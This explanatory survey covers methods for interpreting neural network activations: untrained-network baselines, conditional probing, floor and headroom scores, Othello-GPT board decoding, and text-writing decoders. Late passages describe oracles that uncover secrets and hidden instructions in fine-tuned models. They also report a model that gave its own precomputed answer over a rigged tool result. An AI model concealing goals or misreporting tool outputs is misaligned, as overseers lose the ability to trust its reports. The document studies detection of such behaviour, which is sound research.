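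*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) scores a probe by subtracting the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's accuracy at its best layer. The score is easy to read, but selection can inflate both accuracies, since each is the highest of several.

### Why untrained networks score well

A layer with random weights computes random weighted sums of its inputs. If it has at least as many units as inputs, those sums almost certainly determine the inputs, and a linear decoder can recover them.

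Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. This can lose information, but it also creates nonlinear features that a linear decoder can use. For the lamp with two switches, a linear decoder needed the product *ab* as well as *a* and *b*. A unit that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) supplies this product, because it outputs 1 only when both switches are up. Almost any random unit that is positive for some of the four switch settings and zero for others also works. A linear decoder can therefore succeed on an untrained layer when it fails on the raw input.

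This fits Alain and Bengio's finding that probe error fell with depth in an untrained digit classifier, most sharply at the first ReLU. Everything before that ReLU is linear, so it adds nothing that a linear probe couldn't compute from the input.

Classifiers can also score well on sentence vectors from an untrained encoder. In *No Training Required* (2019), Wieting and Kiela tested sentence encoders with random weights. In one version, the word vectors were also random, so only the classifier was trained. With 4,096 numbers per sentence vector, the classifier distinguished subjective from objective sentences with 88.5% accuracy and sorted questions by type with 85.0% accuracy. With 300 numbers, it scored 80.5% and 72.4%, probably because shorter vectors make it harder to tell which words a sentence contains. Pretrained word vectors raised the best random encoder's score by an average of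 5.4 points over ten tasks.

An untrained network's baseline score depends on which weights the experimenter randomises. A probe on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, which used ELMo's trained word vectors, scored 96.3% on parts of speech, while a linear probe on GPT-2 with random weights scored 38.8%. The networks and data also differ, but the trained word vectors probably explain much of the gap.

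Comparing a score with those of random networks also helps judge how surprising it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a dead fish whose brain scan seemed to show responses to human emotions. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and testing whether the trained network scores higher, much as a permutation test compares a score with those from shuffled labels. According to the paper, the hard cases are scores far above chance but not far above those of randomised networks.

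The paper lists several alternatives to randomising everything:

- Randomising a single block tests whether the result depends on that block's learned weights.
- Rotating the hidden state randomly is useful for testing claims about individual units. It doesn't affect an ordinary linear decoder, which can undo the rotation.
- Partly trained copies show when in training the state becomes readable.

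*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the individual activations of three language models. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for copies with random weights and 0.5 for guessing. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors that survive the random mixing.

Randomising all the weights changes many things at once, so the gap between trained and random networks doesn't reveal which change mattered. Spiridonov and colleagues started from a random layer and copied over one property of the trained layer at a time. They measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the layer's input from its output. A weight matrix can be written as

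*W* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

where the singular vectors in *U* and *V* are the directions that the layer reads and writes, and the singular values in Σ are how strongly it stretches each one. Copying the trained singular vectors made the input easier to reconstruct in 11 of 13 models. Copying the singular values made it harder, and so did matching how often each unit was active. Training can thus have opposing effects on the same score, and a small gap between trained and random networks doesn't mean that training changed little. Spiridonov and colleagues tested only how well the input survives, but the same controls would work for an environment state.

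### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score can mislead when the baseline and the hidden state contain different parts of the environment state. Suppose a building has ten lamps, each on half the time. The current camera image shows nine of them, and the network's hidden state stores only the tenth, which was visible earlier. A decoder trained on the image gets nine lamps right and guesses the tenth, for an average accuracy of 95%. A decoder trained on the hidden state gets one right and guesses nine, for 55%. The difference is −40 points, even though the hidden state stores the one lamp that the image doesn't show.

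Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both decoders:

baselined score = Perf(*h*) − Perf(*B*)

conditional score = Perf([*B*; *h*]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

Perf is the decoder's performance, *B* is the baseline, and [*B*; *h*] joins the baseline and the hidden state into one vector. The zeros keep the vector the same length when the hidden state is missing. In the building, the conditional score is 100 − 95 = 5 points. If performance is negative cross-entropy, the conditional score estimates the usable information that the hidden state adds to the baseline.

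Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to check Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's first layer does better on parts of speech because words are easier to identify there. With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, the baselined scores for coarse parts of speech were 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so word identity explains about half of the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later language model with twelve layers, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers, but they found that only the part already present in the word vectors faded.

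The conditional score still has no natural scale. Five points is a small gain, but in the building it is the largest gain possible.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, an October preprint by a single independent researcher, supplies the missing scale. Let *I* be everything the network received and *O* a restricted part of it, chosen by the experimenter. The *floor* and the *ceiling* for an environment state *s* are

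floor = 1 − E[Var(*s*|*O*)] / Var(*s*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*s*|*I*)] / Var(*s*)

Var(*s*|*O*) is the variance that remains in the state for a given *O*, so the floor is the best R² that any predictor could achieve from *O* alone. The ceiling is the best it could achieve from the full input. Their difference is the *headroom*, and the decoder's share of it is

U = (R² of the decoder − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

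Recovery has the same form, with the majority guess as its floor and 1 as its ceiling. A decoder can score below the floor because the network may have discarded part of *O*, but it can't exceed the true ceiling if the hidden state depends only on the input.

Very different raw scores can correspond to similar shares. Garg decoded a property of genes from scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The property depends partly on sequencing depth, which is in the input, and partly on biological variation, which the network has to infer. In one dataset, the decoder's R² was 0.81 and depth alone gave a floor of 0.60, so the share, U, was 0.57. In another, R² was 0.57 and the floor was 0.13, so U was 0.52. The ceiling was 0.97 in both.

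### A lower score with the same share of headroom

Garg's main test used small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Each example has 32 studies. Study *i* reports an estimate *x*ᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ², which is large for small or noisy studies. The true effect also differs between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never receives. The ideal weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The decoded state is the logarithm of the total weight:

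*s* = log Σᵢ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling uses the estimates as well. Because the data come from a known formula, Garg could calculate both by numerical integration. After training, Garg tested the networks on noisier studies. For the largest network, the results were:

| | Training conditions | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
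| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The decoder's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score fell too, and the decoder recovered about the same share of the headroom. The drop is therefore not evidence that the representation got worse. (U rose slightly, but its standard deviations over five training runs were 0.06 and 0.08, so the rise is not meaningful.) Conditional probing alone would not have shown this. With linear decoders, the conditional score fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the estimated headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

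Although U stayed steady, the network's prediction error rose twelvefold, and went from 1.03 to 2.08 times the error of a reference method that knows τ². Some of this increase was unavoidable, because τ² is harder to infer from noisy studies. Garg doesn't calculate the lowest error achievable without knowing τ², so it's unclear how much of the rest came from the network making poorer use of what it represents.

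### Two ways to lose headroom

Headroom disappears when the floor rises to the ceiling or the ceiling falls to the floor.

The floor rises when the state barely depends on the hidden variable, a condition Garg calls weak target sensitivity. A study with sampling variance σ² = 0.1 has a weight of 10 if the hidden variable τ² is 0 and 1.7 if τ² is 0.5. With σ² = 10, the weights are 0.100 and 0.095. If every study has a sampling variance that large, the sampling variances almost determine the total weight, and a network that ignores τ² can score nearly as well as one that infers it.

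The ceiling falls when the input reveals little about the hidden variable, a problem called weak identification. In a meta-analysis, for example, the between-study variance τ² is hard to infer from noisy studies because their estimates scatter widely whatever τ² is. If the overall effect were known, each study would provide information about τ² in proportion to 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)², where σᵢ² is the study's sampling variance, so doubling a study's total variance would cut its contribution to a quarter. In an extreme case, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tried to decode velocity from networks that saw one video frame at a time. The ceiling there is about zero, so the decoder's failure is not evidence against the networks.

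Garg proves an upper bound on the headroom for each case. Write *z* for the hidden variable and *x* for the evidence about it that *O* leaves out:

headroom ≤ E[*L*(*O*)² Var(*z*|*O*)] / Var(*s*)

headroom ≤ *M*² I(*x*;*z*|*O*) / (2 Var(*s*))

*L*(*O*) is the most that the state can change per unit of *z*, *M* is the largest change in the state that *z* can cause, and I(*x*;*z*|*O*) is the mutual information, in nats, between the evidence and the hidden variable for a given *O*. The headroom is therefore small if either the state hardly responds to *z* or the input carries little information about *z*. In the meta-analysis, the headroom shrank by 0.44. The rising floor accounts for 0.08 of that and the falling ceiling for 0.36, so the main problem was weak identification.

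### Places, truth and user attributes

Garg also calculated floors for four published claims about what networks represent. One claim is about the Othello board, and the other three are about language models. For those three, Garg calculated the floors from counts of short strings of characters or words in the input.

This kind of floor means something different from the one in the meta-analysis. There, the sampling variances lack information about τ², whereas a place name in principle identifies the place. The text classifier lacks knowledge because it can learn only from the probe's own training examples. The headroom is therefore whatever the language model adds, including facts it memorised in training. Nobody can calculate the ceiling in these cases, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make a positive U smaller.

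In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are and when events happened. They had decoded coordinates and dates from its activations at the end of each name or headline. The table compares their R² with Garg's floors, for versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters:

| What the probe locates | Floor | R² (7B / 70B) | U (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
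| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name is a good clue to where in the world the place is, but the probes do far better than spelling alone allows. This isn't true for places in New York City, where the smaller model's score is below the floor set by spelling and the larger model's is within the floor's 95% confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37). Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which is enough to explain the scores. Larger models may simply make better use of these clues, rather than form maps of cities, as Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested they might.

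Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements differ along a single direction in a model's activations. On most of their datasets, Garg's text classifier did little better than chance at telling true statements from false ones, but it scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two datasets that compare numbers. A statement that begins "ninety-five is larger than" is probably true however it ends, so a probe trained and tested on such statements gives little evidence that the activations encode truth.

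Tests on a different kind of statement are more informative. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on translations from Spanish, the text classifier scored 0.49 and the published probes scored 0.97, which is good evidence that the probes had found more than wording. But when trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the text classifier was always wrong, because the clue reverses. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, so it had probably learned much the same clue. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

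Comparison with a text classifier gives the least support to the claim that Llama-2-Chat represents its users' attributes. In 2024, Chen and colleagues decoded a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's text classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98, and each probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's confidence interval. Language models had written the conversations by playing users with given attributes, so the attributes were often plain from the text. Some of the clues were also specific to the model that wrote them. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy for gender was 0.76, compared with 0.92 on the mixed data. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users' attributes, but testing that requires conversations in which they are less obvious from the text.

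### The choice of floor

U depends on what the experimenter includes in *O*, and the choice is often not obvious. Garg recommends choosing *O* before looking at the decoder's scores and, in unclear cases, reporting a series of increasingly informative floors. In a test on molecules, the least informative floor used only the chemical elements and total charge, and the most informative added properties such as shape and heat capacity. For one of the two energies decoded, U changed only from 0.71 to 0.69. In Othello, by contrast, U for a linear decoder of the discs' colours changes from positive to negative when the floor includes who placed each disc.

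A baseline score is also an estimate that depends on the amount of training data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that predicting whether a text was toxic from its word counts scored 0.836 after training on 500 labelled examples and 0.904 after about 5,000. If the hidden-state decoder is trained on 5,000 examples and the baseline on 500, the comparison wrongly attributes the effect of the extra data to the network's hidden states.

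Uncertainty in the floor can decide whether a result is significant. In *Excess Separability*, another single-author preprint, Braun (2026) tried to decode whether a language model had seen benchmark questions during training. Such a decoder can succeed just because the seen and unseen questions differ in topic or style, so Braun subtracted an estimate of that effect. Across random splits of the data, the estimate's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used for the test. Accounting for this variation raised the *p*-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

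### Unknown ceilings

The ceiling is exactly 1 in a game where the moves determine the board. In a small simulator with hidden variables, the experimenter can sometimes calculate it, as Garg did for the meta-analysis. For video, robots or language, experimenters usually substitute the score of the best decoder trained on the full input. If that decoder is weak, the ceiling is too low and U is too high. In the meta-analysis under training conditions, the exact ceiling was 0.82, but a linear decoder on the full input reached only 0.63. With 0.63 as the ceiling, a linear decoder on the hidden state had a U of 0.95, although its R² was just 0.60.

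Garg's estimated ceilings for the molecules, 0.63 and 0.69, may have the same problem. The energies come from a quantum-chemical calculation on the molecule's structure, so a better decoder with the full structure could probably score much higher.

Spiridonov and colleagues used another kind of upper reference, a layer of the same size trained to make its input easy to reconstruct. It scored higher than the pretrained and random layers almost everywhere. Unlike the score of a decoder on the full input, its score reflects how much a layer of that width can hold, but it also depends on how well the training worked.

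U is least reliable when the headroom is small. For the user's education, the floor was 0.97, and a second probe that Chen and colleagues used to steer the model scored 0.93. This four-point difference gives a U of −1.17. In such cases, Garg compares the decoder's score directly with the floor, which doesn't require a ceiling.

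## Decoding the Othello board from a language model

Since 2022, the main test case for decoding environment states has been a small network that receives lists of moves from the board game Othello but never the board itself. Researchers have correctly decoded between 75% and over 99% of the board's squares from the network's hidden states, depending on the decoder and how they labelled the discs.

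Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Black goes first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

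### A network that sees only moves

*Emergent World Representations* introduced Othello-GPT, a network that has the architecture of a small GPT language model, with eight layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square outside the starting four. The input includes no explicit information about the board, such as which squares are neighbours. The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only task was to predict the next move. A second version trained on roughly 110,000 championship games.

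The first version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the first version's low error rate. Another network, trained without the quarter of games that began with one of the four possible openings, still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

### Black, white or empty

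For each square, the researchers trained a decoder to say whether it was black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that the decoders got wrong in each layer, for the network trained on random games and for an untrained copy:

| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, trained network | MLP, untrained network | MLP, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
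| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Always guessing "empty" is right for about 47% of squares and wrong for about 53%. (The paper gives the error as 47% in one place and seemingly as 52.95% in another. After *t* moves, 60 − *t* squares are empty, which averages about 30 out of 64 over a full game, so 47% must be the share of correct guesses.)

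A better reference point is a decoder that knows which squares are occupied but guesses the colour of each disc at random. It would be wrong on half of the 53% of squares that are occupied, or 26.5% of all squares. Occupancy is easy to work out because every occupied square outside the centre appears in the move sequence. The linear decoder does no better than this reference point on the untrained network. On the trained one, its best error is 20.4%. If it identifies every empty square, it gets the colour of about 62% of discs right.

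The MLP's lowest error, 1.7%, means that it decodes about 97% of discs correctly. On the untrained network, it is hardly more accurate than the linear decoder, so it can't work out the flips from whatever trace of the moves a random network preserves. Its advantage on the trained network must therefore depend on something that network learned. Chance variation in training the decoders can't explain the advantage, because the errors had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 percentage points over 100 random seeds. For the championship network, the lowest errors were 23.6% with linear decoders and 9.4% with MLPs.

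*Emergent World Representations* concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation is nonlinear "in an essential way". However, comparing the trained network with an untrained one can't rule out that the trained network stores some simpler quantity from which the MLP probe computes the board.

### Mine and theirs

The simpler quantity is whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that some of the network's units were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. Nanda then trained one linear decoder on odd moves and another on even moves. Each was almost perfect on its own half of the data, and worked reasonably well on the other half with its black and white answers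 swapped.

The disc on D5 in the opening of a game shows the difference between the two kinds of label:

| Position | Colour of D5 | Player to move | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | White | Black | Theirs |
| Black plays C5, which flips D5 | Black | White | Theirs |
| White plays C4, which flips D4 | Black | Black | Mine |
| Black makes any legal move | Black | White | Theirs |

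The disc stays black in the last three rows, but its relative label changes from row to row. Suppose one direction in the hidden state represents this label, with positive values for "mine" and negative values for "theirs". A positive value then means black when black is to move, and white when white is to move. A linear decoder for black has to give this direction a single weight, so either sign will be wrong on about half the moves.

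As with the lamp with two switches, a disc is white when exactly one of the statements "black is to move" and "this disc is mine" is true. No weighted sum of the two can express that, but a small MLP can, and Nanda suspected that the original MLP decoders had learned to do this.

The relative labels also suit the network's task better. The legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, so with relative labels the network needs only one set of rules for both players. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that some of the network's attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier moves, draw only on the player's own moves or only on the opponent's.

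They then tested the decoders on 1,000 held-out games. The best linear decoder for black and white got 75.0% of squares right, and the best MLP got 98.7%. The best linear decoder for mine and theirs got 99.6%, up from 90.9% at the first point they measured. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that in deeper models the board generally becomes easier to decode linearly from layer to layer. Editing the hidden state along the new directions changed the network's predicted moves as expected.

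Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline is less useful. A linear decoder on a random network got 34% to 37% of squares right, which is worse than always guessing "empty", so the decoder's training probably went wrong. A stronger baseline in the same paper picks the most common state of each square at each point in the game and gets 61.8% of squares right.

The researchers could also decode which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of up to 0.97. In relative terms, a flipped disc is "theirs" both before the move and for the next player, while every other disc changes its label. A program could update the board by swapping all the labels except those of the flipped discs. But the network can't do this one move at a time, because it has only eight layers for up to 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues didn't work out how the network uses the information about flips to calculate the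 board.

### Errors late in the game

Nanda and colleagues found that their linear decoders became less accurate towards the end of games, which an average over whole games hides. They also compared the earliest layer where all 64 squares were decoded correctly with the earliest layer where they could read off the correct legal moves. From about move 30, they could sometimes read off the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often as the game went on. It still happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make each move legal.

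When the board is nearly full, most of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them without computing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network fails to compute the whole board because it has learned such a shortcut, or learned the shortcut because it has difficulty computing the board. Either way, a high average decoding score doesn't guarantee that the hidden states encode the board before the network has computed its prediction.

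Decoding accuracy also depends on how recently a square changed. *Emergent World Representations* reports that MLPs of moderate size did worse on squares that had just changed and on those that had not changed for a long time. The researchers suggest that the network takes a while to update its information about a square and later starts to lose it.

### A board on which no disc ever flips

Much of the board is predictable without working out any flips. Garg measured how much, using the released network and 1,000 new games of random legal play. Three floors give a classifier more and more information about each square:

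- The first has only the move number and the square's position on the board.
- The second adds how far the square is from the latest move, and whether one of the last four moves was on it and who made it.
- The third adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago.

The third floor amounts to a board on which every disc keeps the colour it had when someone placed it. The classifiers' accuracies were 0.62, 0.66 and 0.80, compared with 0.46 for always guessing "empty". With the third floor's information, the classifier knows which squares are empty and gets the colour of 64% of the discs right. The table shows how much of the headroom above each floor Garg's decoders recovered:

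| Decoder | Accuracy | First floor | Second floor | Third floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 0.745 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| Black/white, MLP allowed | 0.892 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs, linear | 0.986 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The linear decoder for black and white is less accurate than a classifier that ignores flips. Part of the gap arises because that classifier is more flexible than a linear decoder. With a linear classifier instead, the third floor is 0.76 and the decoder's share of headroom is −0.07. Even so, adding the hidden state to the placement features did not improve a linear decoder's accuracy, which changed by −0.001. The original linear decoders were somewhat more accurate than Garg's, but their best accuracy of 79.6% is about the same as the 0.80 floor.

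The MLP's share of 0.45 is probably too low, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. An accuracy of 98.3%, the best in *Emergent World Representations*, would correspond to a share of about 0.91.

Garg also recalculated the floors for "mine" and "theirs", which tests whether the new labels were easier to predict. The third floor was 0.81, about one point higher than before, while the linear decoder's accuracy rose by 24 points. The gain must therefore come from how the network stores the board.

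Garg notes that the floor would be higher if it included rough rules for guessing flips. But it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion about the mine/theirs decoder. Even with a floor of 0.90, the decoder would recover 0.086 of the remaining 0.10, or 86%.

### Other networks and other rules

Results from one network may not hold for others. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time.

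They looked for a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's instead of training decoders on labelled boards. They trained the map either on pairs of hidden states for the same position or, without pairs, by adversarial training that makes the two sets of hidden states hard to tell apart. Without pairs, the average cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%, where 100% means the vectors point in the same direction.

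Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a representation of the board than the earlier decoders provided. But they compare the models with each other, not with the true board. All the models read the same moves, so they could be similar because they all keep a record of those moves. Including untrained models would help test this, but the main results have none. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, between 24% and 38% of their predicted moves were illegal, so high similarity evidently doesn't require the models to have learned the game well.

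*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) kept the architecture of Othello-GPT and changed the game. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped row. In another, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, so the list of moves no longer directly shows which squares are empty. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares. Linear decoders for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" worked in every variant, though less well in early layers and in networks that had learned two games at once. The relative encoding is therefore not specific to one trained network or one set of rules.

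Chawla and colleagues also compared the decoders' weights for networks that had learned two games. Each decoder has 192 weight vectors, one for each of the three states of each square. Corresponding vectors for ordinary Othello and the game with scrambled names had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. After the researchers applied the rotation that best lined up the two sets, the similarity rose to 0.98.

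The same search on shuffled weight vectors reached 0.68, so the evidence for a shared board is the gap between 0.68 and 0.98, not the full rise from 0.03. The search can align even unrelated vectors fairly well because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 adjustable parameters, while the 192 vectors contain only 98,304 numbers. It can't align them perfectly because a rotation preserves the angles between the vectors it rotates.

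A second test avoids the problem by using new games. Chawla and colleagues estimated one rotation from pairs of hidden states, then applied it while the network read games of ordinary Othello that were not used for the estimate. In every layer but the last, applying the rotation made the network predict the right moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly.

### Choosing what to decode

The linear decoder's 75% showed only that the network didn't store black and white linearly, although it looked like evidence that the board wasn't stored linearly at all. A low score can mean that the network lacks the information or that the experimenter tried to decode the wrong variable. In Othello, the large gap between the linear decoder and the MLP suggested the second explanation. So did the fact that linear decoders worked on odd and even moves separately. Splitting the data this way takes little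 extra effort when a known variable, such as the turn, might change the meaning of a direction.

Decoding the wrong variable doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. Nanda and colleagues describe a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects, because the force depends on it. Whether this counts as a linear representation depends on whether one regards distance or its square as the natural quantity. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear decoder of distance from its square has an R² of 0.94, so an experimenter might never notice the mismatch. In Othello, the relationship between a disc's colour and whether it belongs to the current player reverses with every move, so a linear decoder can't recover one from the other.

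Changing the target also changes what counts as the decoder. A linear decoder for "mine" and "theirs" becomes a nonlinear decoder for black and white when its labels are swapped on every other move. The swap is harmless because it depends only on whose turn it is, which gives no information about which discs have been flipped. But an encoding that depended on the entire list of moves could itself compute much of the board state that the network is supposed to have computed.

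Some encodings are also easier to decode than others. Suppose the target is the colour each disc had when it was placed. A decoder could get nearly every square right because the list of moves contains the answer, but the floor would be equally high, leaving no headroom. Trying many encodings and keeping the highest-scoring one tends to select targets like this, so experimenters need to recalculate the floor for each encoding, as Garg did.

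Selecting an encoding by chance is less of a concern for Othello, where decoders train on thousands of games and the gain was 24 points. It could matter a lot in a small dataset with dozens of candidate encodings. A control for this is to repeat the entire search on an untrained copy of the network and compare the best result from each. The winning encoding, like the chosen layer, should also be tested on fresh games.

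## Decoders that write text

In Othello, a linear decoder failed until the researchers chose the right labels for the discs. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of what the hidden states might encode, so some researchers train a second language model that takes the activations as input and describes them in sentences. This decoder can describe things that nobody thought to look for. But it has already learned a lot about language and the world before it receives any activations, so its score is harder to interpret than a linear probe's.

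### Answering questions about activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about the activations of another language model, the target. Their training data are artificial conversations in which an instruction tells the target how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The answers to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" come from the instruction. The decoder receives the target's activations from one layer, followed by a question, and learns to produce the answer. In some examples, the activations come only from the user's message and the reply, not the instruction.

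Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million training examples of three kinds. Some came from the LatentQA conversations, and others were yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive. In the third kind, the decoder reads the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) and has to write the tokens that came just before or after them. This needs no labels, so any text will do. The decoder, called an activation oracle, receives each activation *v* through a placeholder token in its prompt:

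*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own hidden state at that token. Dividing *v* by its length removes the activation's magnitude, so the oracle receives only its direction.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of these models each hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. However, the oracles often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence.

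### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a method developed at the AI company Anthropic that doesn't need questions with known answers. An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the target. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation *h* and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and outputs a vector that should be as close as possible to *h*. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is R² calculated for the whole vector.

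Copies of the target produce nonsense in these roles without further training, so the researchers gave them a warm start using summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write the summary from the snippet's last activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation and was trained to favour the kind that helped the reconstructor rebuild it. The reconstructor trained on the same descriptions.

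The reconstruction loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. Some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text while their FVE increased. To check the finished NLAs for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

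### The right event with the wrong people

A language model also answered questions using only the descriptions. On classification questions about the input, its accuracy with descriptions from the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning, so most of that accuracy was already present after the warm start.

The researchers also compared the descriptions with other methods. Features from sparse autoencoders generally supported the descriptions, although the descriptions were often more specific than any feature. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a calculation whose answer was 491. The researchers rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this, finding that a feature for "ends with 91" was active while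 the model was still reading the problem.

Agreement on broad themes is compatible with many false details. In a preprint, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model answered questions from each description, and another checked every claim in it against the input text:

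| Target model | Classification questions (%) | Picking the true continuation from ten (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

Both kinds of result can come from the same description. Suppose the input is "Maria lent Tom her bicycle", and the description is of a woman named Anna lending a friend her car. Someone who reads only the description can correctly say that the text is about lending and that the lender is a woman, but will get the people and the object wrong. In a real example from Lek and colleagues, the input is about Jonn Hart, the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly mentions someone's real name, but gives it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

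Reconstruction does little to discourage this. Suppose the kind of event explains 70% of the variance in the activations, and the names and objects explain the rest. If the names in descriptions are unreliable, the reconstructor learns to ignore them. It then reaches an FVE of 0.70 whether the description says "Anna lends a friend her car" or "a woman lends someone something". A wrong name might even improve the reconstruction, since "Gellell" and "Ellzell" slightly resemble "Grizzell" and could carry some information about the real name.

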